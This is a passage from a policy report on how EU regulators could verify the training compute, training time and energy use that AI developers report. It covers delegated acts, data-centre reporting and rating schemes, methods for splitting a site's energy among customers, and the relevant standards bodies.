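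A map of clusters shows which companies could train a model, but not whether they have done so. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips would reach the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOPs in about 20 hours, but they could also be used for many other things. The map would be most useful for deciding which companies to ask, because few own hardware on this scale.

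Employees may know things that no outside record shows, such as an unreported run or a total that managers changed. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which prohibits retaliation against people who report breaches. The study would consider staff at cloud companies as well as developers, and leaves open whether the directive gives enough protection for this purpose. A regulator cannot count on receiving such reports, and one person's account needs supporting documents. But whistleblowers are one of the few sources that could reveal a deliberate falsehood in figures that otherwise agree.

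Erben and colleagues also discuss chips that would log their own activity for inspectors, which in principle would give the strongest assurance. The technology was not available when they wrote in 2025, and chipmakers, cloud companies, developers and many governments would have to cooperate to make it work.

### Auditors and financial filings

Independent auditors could see more than a regulator who relies on forms submitted by developers. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that leading companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. His aim is to make agreements to slow AI development enforceable, but auditors with access to the same records could also check a single model's reported training compute. Anthropic plans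 to host evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor the division of compute, among other things.

Stock market rules may lead developers to disclose further evidence. Anthropic filed a registration statement in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the filing did not yet include the company's contracts to buy computing power, which they believe US rules require. Such contracts would help outsiders judge whether a company's claims about its total compute were plausible, but would not show how much of it went into any one model.

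Most of these checks concern FLOPs, and energy figures are harder to verify. To confirm a developer's reported energy use, a regulator would need meter readings from the data centre's operator. The EU's form does not ask for the operator's name or the data centre's location, so the AI Office would first have to identify the operator.

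## How could standards for training time and data-centre energy be set?

Meter readings can confirm a developer's energy figure only if the regulator also knows which machines and hours the readings cover. No EU rule specifies this for AI models, though the AI Act allows the European Commission to write one. Data centres in the EU already report their total energy use under a different law. The data centre's operator knows how much electricity the building used and the developer knows which jobs its chips were running, but often neither knows both.

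### Three routes to a common method

The most direct route is a delegated act under Article 53(5) of the AI Act, which lets the Commission set out how to measure and calculate the items in Annex XI, particularly computing resources, training time and energy. A delegated act would bind every developer that has to keep the documentation. Parliament and the Council can't amend such an act, but either can block it by objecting within three months, or six if they extend the period. Article 53(5) covers only methods, so to add an item to the annex, such as the location of the hardware, the Commission would have to use Article 53(6), which lets it update the annex as technology develops.

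Article 40 offers a slower route, through harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to develop a standard. Their expert committees write a draft, and national standards bodies vote on it. Companies don't have to follow the resulting standard, but those that do gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat them as complying with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Article 40 requires the Commission to request work on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. Late standards were a main reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so this route could take years.

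Developers could also agree on a method themselves and record it in a revised code of practice. This would be the quickest option and the easiest to update when hardware changes. But it would bind only the companies that sign, and they would be writing the rules for their own reports.

The routes can be combined. A standards committee could work out the engineering details of metering, and a short delegated act could make the method compulsory and settle policy questions, such as whether failed runs count.

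### The Commission's record since 2024

According to Kroet's *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act*, AI Office officials described a similar plan at an online event in November 2024. Laura Jugel, a legal officer, said the Office was asking standards groups to look for a method that would make documentation comparable. Kilian Gross, a head of unit, said that once the method existed, the Commission could put it in a delegated act. Their colleague Irina Orssich recalled that energy had come up during negotiations on the Act, but that it had been "hardly possible to measure it".

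By February 2026, an internal document had de-prioritised the common method for calculating energy use for the year, along with the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Procedural rules for general-purpose models remained a priority. That order makes some sense, because the AI Office needed those procedures before its enforcement powers began in August, and developers can document energy use without a common method. But it means the first forms the AI Office requests will contain figures calculated in different ways.

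Some preparatory work continued in April, when the Commission opened a consultation for AI developers that ran until 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The consultation was part of a study the Commission had commissioned on energy-efficient, low-emission AI. According to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*, the Commission mainly asked companies that develop or deploy models, and their suppliers, how easily they could obtain energy data for training and use, and which performance indicators would suit AI. The indicators matter because efficiency has to be measured as energy per unit of something, such as tokens, completed tasks or points on a test.

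Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* notes that the AI Office promised a summary of the combined answers. More than six months after the deadline, neither the summary nor the study's results appear to be public. Outsiders therefore don't know whether developers told the Commission that they can get readings from their data centres. Their ability to get those readings would largely determine what a standard could require.

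The study is also meant to help design a possible energy and emissions label for AI. According to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*, the Commission has no legal basis for one under the AI Act. Article 53 covers documentation for authorities and downstream firms, whereas a label informs the public. The Energy Efficiency Directive does expressly empower the Commission to set up a rating scheme for data centres. A compulsory label for models would probably need new legislation, but a voluntary one would not.

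The data-centre scheme gives some idea of how long a method could take. The technical study began in January 2025, and the Commission adopted the rules 20 months later, with two rounds of reported data to draw on. At the same pace, counting from the April 2026 consultation, a method for AI models would arrive around December 2027, after the August 2027 deadline for developers to document their older models.

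### What data centres already report

The 2023 directive and a 2024 regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), require annual reports from data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. That is a low threshold for AI, since about 390 H100s reach it if each counts as 1.28 kW, its share of the server's rating. The reports cover energy, water, renewable electricity, waste heat and temperature settings. From these the Commission calculates four ratios:

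- power usage effectiveness (PUE)
- water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water used per kilowatt-hour of computing
- the energy reuse factor, the share of energy that the site passes on, for example as heat for nearby buildings
- the renewable energy factor, the share of energy from renewable sources

None of the four separates AI from other computing, and operators do not have to name the models that ran on their machines.

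The 2024 regulation requires operators to measure the computing equipment's energy at the backup power system or, failing that, at the power distribution units. Ebert and colleagues explain that the Commission's expert study recommended the backup system because many sites had no meters beyond it and because colocation operators, who rent space and power to customers, have no direct access to the servers those customers install.

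A revised draft from July 2026 moved the measurement of computing energy from the power distribution units to the racks. This should make PUE values more precise but will tend to make them higher, and therefore worse, although the law firm Linklaters expects the change to improve them (*Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, 2026). Suppose a site uses 125 GWh and its power distribution units supply 100 GWh to the computing equipment, which gives a PUE of 1.25. If 2% of that energy is lost on the way to the racks, they receive 98 GWh, and the same site has a PUE of 1.28.

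Rack meters would help AI developers because a large training cluster usually fills whole racks, as Reflection's did with 72 GPUs in each. An operator can therefore assign a rack's reading to one customer, whereas a reading from the backup system may cover dozens.

Many operators have not complied with the reporting duty. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) cites an unnamed Commission official who said that only half of the 770 data centres required to report did so this year. But *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, from the International Institute of Refrigeration, gives about 770 as the number of sites that took part in the first round, or 36% of the more than 2,000 eligible. If the official meant half of those 770, about 385 sites reported this year, under a fifth of all eligible sites.

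The quality of the data is also in doubt. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes problems with reliability and reporting formats since the first round, and says that confidentiality concerns compromised the second. Rules for AI models could have the same problems, and a precise method is of little use if half the companies don't report.

### The rating scheme of September 2026

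On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme based on these reports. The EU database will automatically generate a public electronic label for each covered data centre. Linklaters says the first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Each label will be valid for a year. Smaller sites and those still under construction can join voluntarily.

The label grades PUE and WUE separately from A to G. In the March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) put a PUE of up to 1.15 in class A, up to 1.25 in class B and up to 1.35 in class C. Class G starts above 1.90. For water, class A covers up to 0.10 litres per kilowatt-hour and class G starts above 1.00. The July draft kept both scales and also had the label show energy sourcing, support for new generating capacity, grid flexibility and readiness to reuse waste heat, but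 without A to G grades.

#### Annual green certificates

Critics object to how the scheme counts green electricity. Mereu, citing the news site EUobserver, points out that a data centre running on coal or gas at night could still claim to use green energy by buying enough certificates over the year. The environmental standards group ECOS (2025) had wanted certificates excluded.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the March draft set conditions on when and where producers generated the certified power. The July draft dropped the time condition from the basic indicator and accepted certificates from any connected electricity market. It kept time-matching in a separate indicator for new capacity, so the Commission would show a strict figure next to a lenient one. Under the July draft, certificates cannot change an A to G grade, because neither PUE nor WUE depends on the source of the electricity.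 Mereu's view that certificates could earn fossil-fuelled sites high ratings therefore does not hold for these grades, but certificates can still make the sourcing figure look much cleaner than the local grid.

#### Climate, water and secrecy

CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) that the EU-wide scale applies the same criteria in Finland and southern Spain, although cooling is harder in a hot climate. The Commission responded with a document that relates PUE to local weather, but CCIA notes that this document does not affect the grade.

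Whether this is a flaw depends on how the number is used. An adjusted PUE would be a fairer measure of how well an operator runs its cooling, but the unadjusted PUE is correct for calculating a model's energy use, because a building in Spain does use the extra electricity. CCIA also warns that operators may improve their water grade by choosing cooling that uses more energy. Separate grades for water and energy at least make that trade-off visible.

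In *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), Lighthouse Reports makes almost the opposite complaint, that the public learns too little. The labels show ratios, while each site's energy and water use stays confidential. The journalists' group asked for the full data in all 27 member states, as it describes in *Data Centre Silence* (2026). It has now complained to the body that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information.

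The missing totals matter a great deal to people who live near a data centre, but less for estimating a model's energy use, where the site's PUE is often more useful. For the Commission's example run of 370,000 H100-hours, PUEs from 1.09 to 1.58 gave totals of 387 to 561 MWh. Knowing only that the site is in class B narrows the range to 408 to 444 MWh. However, the reader has to know which site was used, and the AI Act's documentation form has no field for this.

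#### Scrutiny and minimum standards

Parliament and the Council had two months to object to the scheme, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). That period ended in late November unless one of them asked for more time, and there is no public sign of an objection. The Commission plans a first review by the end of 2028. The July draft listed possible additions, including audits of the reported data and efficiency indicators for computing equipment.

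Minimum standards are at an earlier stage. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) says a consultation is open until 14 December and a legislative proposal should follow in the second quarter of 2027. Mereu expects the standards to become binding then, but this seems to confuse the proposal with the final law, which Parliament and the Council would still have to negotiate. The supporting study runs for 24 months from early 2026, so the Commission plans to propose the standards well before the study ends.

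Under the values Mereu lists as being under discussion, existing sites would need a PUE below 1.5 by 2030, and new sites would need a design value below 1.3 and a measured value below 1.4 within three years of opening. A site at the EU average of about 1.6 that cut its PUE to 1.5 would use about 6% less electricity for the same computing. Sites would also need 100% renewable energy, so the treatment of certificates would matter much more than it does for a label.

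Strict rules may lack political support. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) describes a leaked draft of a voluntary agreement to speed up the expansion.

### Dividing one site's energy among its customers

As with California's site totals, better data-centre reports would still not give the energy of a model when customers share a site. Suppose a data centre uses 7,500 MWh in a month at a PUE of 1.25, so its computing equipment uses 6,000 MWh. It has three customers:

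- Customer A rents about 3,900 H100s to train a model. Its racks use 2,700 MWh.
- Customer B rents the same number of H100s for a chatbot, and the chips are often waiting for users. Its racks use 1,500 MWh.
- Customer C hosts ordinary websites. Its racks use 1,200 MWh.

Network switches and spare servers use the other 600 MWh. A and B have each reserved 5 MW of power, and C has reserved 2.5 MW. The operator could divide the electricity in at least four ways:

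| Method | A | B | C | Not assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack readings only | 2,700 MWh | 1,500 MWh | 1,200 MWh | 2,100 MWh |
| Rack readings × PUE | 3,375 MWh | 1,875 MWh | 1,500 MWh | 750 MWh |
| Whole site, in proportion to rack readings | 3,750 MWh | 2,083 MWh | 1,667 MWh | 0 |
| Whole site, in proportion to reserved power | 3,000 MWh | 3,000 MWh | 1,500 MWh | 0 |

Customer A could honestly report anything from 2,700 to 3,750 MWh, a difference of 39%. If customers report only rack readings, over a quarter of the site's electricity goes unreported. Multiplying those readings by PUE still omits the shared equipment and its cooling. Splitting the site's electricity by reserved power is simple because the figures are in the contracts, but it hides that A's chips run at a much higher load than B's.

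Dividing the whole site's energy use among customers in proportion to their rack readings is probably the best way to calculate each customer's total. The customers' totals then add up to the site's own figure, so an official who had all of them could check the sum. The rack reading alone is more useful for comparing the efficiency of two training methods, because a customer doesn't control how many spare servers the operator keeps.

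Even the 3,750 MWh figure covers all of A's energy use at the data centre, not just one model's training. If A spent 60% of that energy on the final training run, 25% on experiments and 15% on serving an older model, the run used 2,250 MWh. Only A's own job records can show that split, and A would have to repeat the calculation for every month of the run and every site it used. The data centre's public label would correctly show a B for energy, but it would not give any of these quantities.

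### What cloud companies would have to pass on

A developer that rents its chips can do this calculation only if the cloud company supplies the inputs. It would need:

- the metered energy of the machines it used, with the first and last hour of the period
- the point where the operator measured it
- the amount added for networks, storage and spare machines, and the rule for dividing it
- the site's PUE for the same months
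- the site's location, if the developer has to calculate emissions

Germany's 2023 Energy Efficiency Act already contains part of this. Ebert and colleagues explain that it requires data-centre operators to tell customers each year how much energy is directly attributable to them. An annual figure is too coarse for a training run that lasts three weeks, as the first stage of Reflection's Beam did, but the duty shows that operators can be required to divide a site's energy use among its customers.

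When a cloud company rents space from a colocation operator and then rents chips to the developer, the meter readings have to pass through two contracts, which complicates reporting. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the March draft of the rating scheme, partly addresses this by letting colocation operators collect data from their customers anonymously. Operators that can't get all the data must state what percentage of the computer-room floor their figures cover. A standard for AI could similarly require developers to state what share of their GPU-hours the meter readings cover and to estimate the rest.

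EU rules on data centres also apply only within the EU, and many developers train their models elsewhere. A delegated act under the AI Act would apply to a developer wherever it trained a model for the EU market, but not to its cloud company, so the developer would have to negotiate for energy readings in its contract. Large customers can probably manage that, but a start-up renting a few hundred chips has little bargaining power. A standard data sheet for cloud companies would help start-ups most.

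### The standards bodies and their documents

Several organisations have published relevant documents, although most cover either data centres or AI systems in general:

| Body | Published or drafted | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC | The EN 50600-4 series, which includes the PUE method behind EU reporting; a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI | Experts sent by European national standards bodies |
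| ISO and IEC | An international PUE standard; a 2025 technical report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems | Experts sent by national standards bodies worldwide |
| IEEE | P7100, a project to write a standard for measuring AI's environmental impact | Engineers, as individuals or for companies |
| ITU | A 2025 review of ways to measure AI's impact; older guidance on life-cycle assessment | Governments, companies and universities |
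| Green Software Foundation | Software Carbon Intensity, also an ISO/IEC standard, and a version for AI | Mainly technology and consulting companies |

The technical reports give information and advice but set no requirements that a developer could comply with. None of the bodies seems to have an agreed definition of when a training run starts and stops. For training time, the closest precedent is still the timing rule in the MLPerf speed tests.

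In the foreword to *Measuring what matters* (2025), a review by the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), the head of the agency's standards bureau calls standardisation in this area "still in its early stages". The review finds that studies define "training" differently and often leave out research and development. It also finds that most studies rely on estimates because developers and operators publish so few measurements.

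A standard should require developers to measure the energy of the whole system, as the ITU recommends, instead of estimating it from GPU power. The ITU's review gives the most common estimate of training energy as GPU power multiplied by training time and "utilization rate", but does not define utilisation there. A developer might use the share of top speed that the chips achieved, which the Commission put at 50% for its example run. The calculation would then be 370,000 hours × 0.7 kW × 0.5, or about 130 MWh. The best estimate for that run, including the rest of the servers and cooling, is 426 MWh. Multiplying by this kind of utilisation understates energy use because chips that achieve half their top speed still draw most of their maximum power.

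The Green Software Foundation argues that the AI Act leaves out too much, because developers have to document energy but not carbon emissions or the impact of making the hardware. Its own measure includes both:

SCI = (E × I + M) / R

E is the energy used, I is the carbon intensity of the electricity, M is a share of the emissions from manufacturing the hardware, and R is a unit of work, such as one prompt. Léobet and colleagues calculated 36.7 g of CO2 equivalent per GPU-hour for the Jean Zay supercomputer, a figure of roughly this form, with about 20 g from electricity and 17 g mostly from manufacturing. The result depends heavily on R, so a regulator could compare two models only if both developers used the same unit. "One prompt" can mean a short question or an hour of automated work.

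National bodies and companies have added their own methods. A 2026 overview for the G7 by France's Direction générale des Entreprises, a government department, includes a specification from the French standards body AFNOR that covers training and use over a model's full life cycle. It also lists Google's method for Gemini, which covers only use, and notes that the method is meant to support future standards. A company that publishes a detailed method early can influence the eventual standard simply because its draft already exists.

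### Company influence and operators' knowledge

In their 2023 proposal, the Stanford researchers wanted standards bodies to define training time, but warned that industry could dominate the process. Committee work takes years of travel and meetings, which large companies can pay for far more easily than universities or campaign groups can. ECOS can represent environmental groups in European committees, but the national standards bodies hold the votes.

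The way the data-centre scheme was prepared partly supports the warning. The March draft describes two surveys, with 105 and 145 replies, of data-centre owners and operators, industry associations, technology suppliers and academic institutions. It mentions no environmental or consumer groups among the respondents. Lighthouse Reports says the final scheme contains most of the exceptions that companies had lobbied for. But CCIA's complaints show that the industry did not get everything it wanted, and the Commission also drew on a label proposed by the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute.

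Excluding operators and developers would produce a worse standard. Operators know which meters they have, how much power a network switch draws and how often a cluster restarts. In 2024, a committee without them might have required readings from every server, even though many colocation operators had no access to their customers' machines. Only developers can say whether their software can distinguish a failed run from a successful one.

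The warning applies much more strongly to deciding whether failed runs count than to the accuracy of rack meters. Metering is a technical question that operators have little reason to get wrong, while counting failed runs is a policy choice that can greatly change a developer's reported total. For Olmo 3, final training runs caused only 15% of the project's emissions. Operators could reasonably lead on metering and leave the Commission to decide what the total includes, since Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act. Laboratories that publish detailed energy data, such as the Allen Institute, could test a draft on real runs before it became binding.

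### Decisions a usable standard must make

| Decision | Main options |
|---|---|
| When the clock starts | First contact with the training data; first launch, including abandoned attempts; the day the developer reserves the chips |
| When it stops | End of pre-training; last parameter update before release; a new entry for each later version |
| Crashes and pauses | Count them; leave them out; report them separately |
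| Work included | Final run only; failed runs too; separate lines for development and synthetic data |
| Metering point | Chip; server; rack; backup power system; whole building |
| Shared and spare equipment | Leave it out; divide it by metered energy; divide it by reserved power |
| Cooling and losses | The site's annual PUE; its PUE during the run; a company-wide average |
| Missing readings | Manufacturer's power rating; measured average for the same hardware; "not available" |
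| Emissions, if included | Local grid; annual certificates; hourly matching |
| Evidence | Developer's own statement; operator's signed data sheet; independent audit |

Developers can report the final training run and development work on separate lines, so the standard need not decide whether to combine them. It does need one default for each line, because otherwise each company will choose the option that suits it. For missing readings, the standard could follow the March draft on data centres, which sensibly calls for recognised methods where they exist and otherwise for well-founded assumptions that others could reproduce. Companies could then rarely report a figure as "not available".

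The standards for training time and energy have to cover the same GPU-hours. The hypothetical developer used 792,000 GPU-hours for productive pre-training and 1.2 million from first launch to finished model. At 0.96 kW per GPU and a PUE of 1.2, the full 1.2 million GPU-hours use about 1,380 MWh. If the developer had to report only productive hours but all the energy, the reported figures would work out to 1.75 kWh per GPU-hour instead of the actual 1.15. An official would suspect a mistake or a very inefficient data centre, even though the developer had followed both rules correctly.
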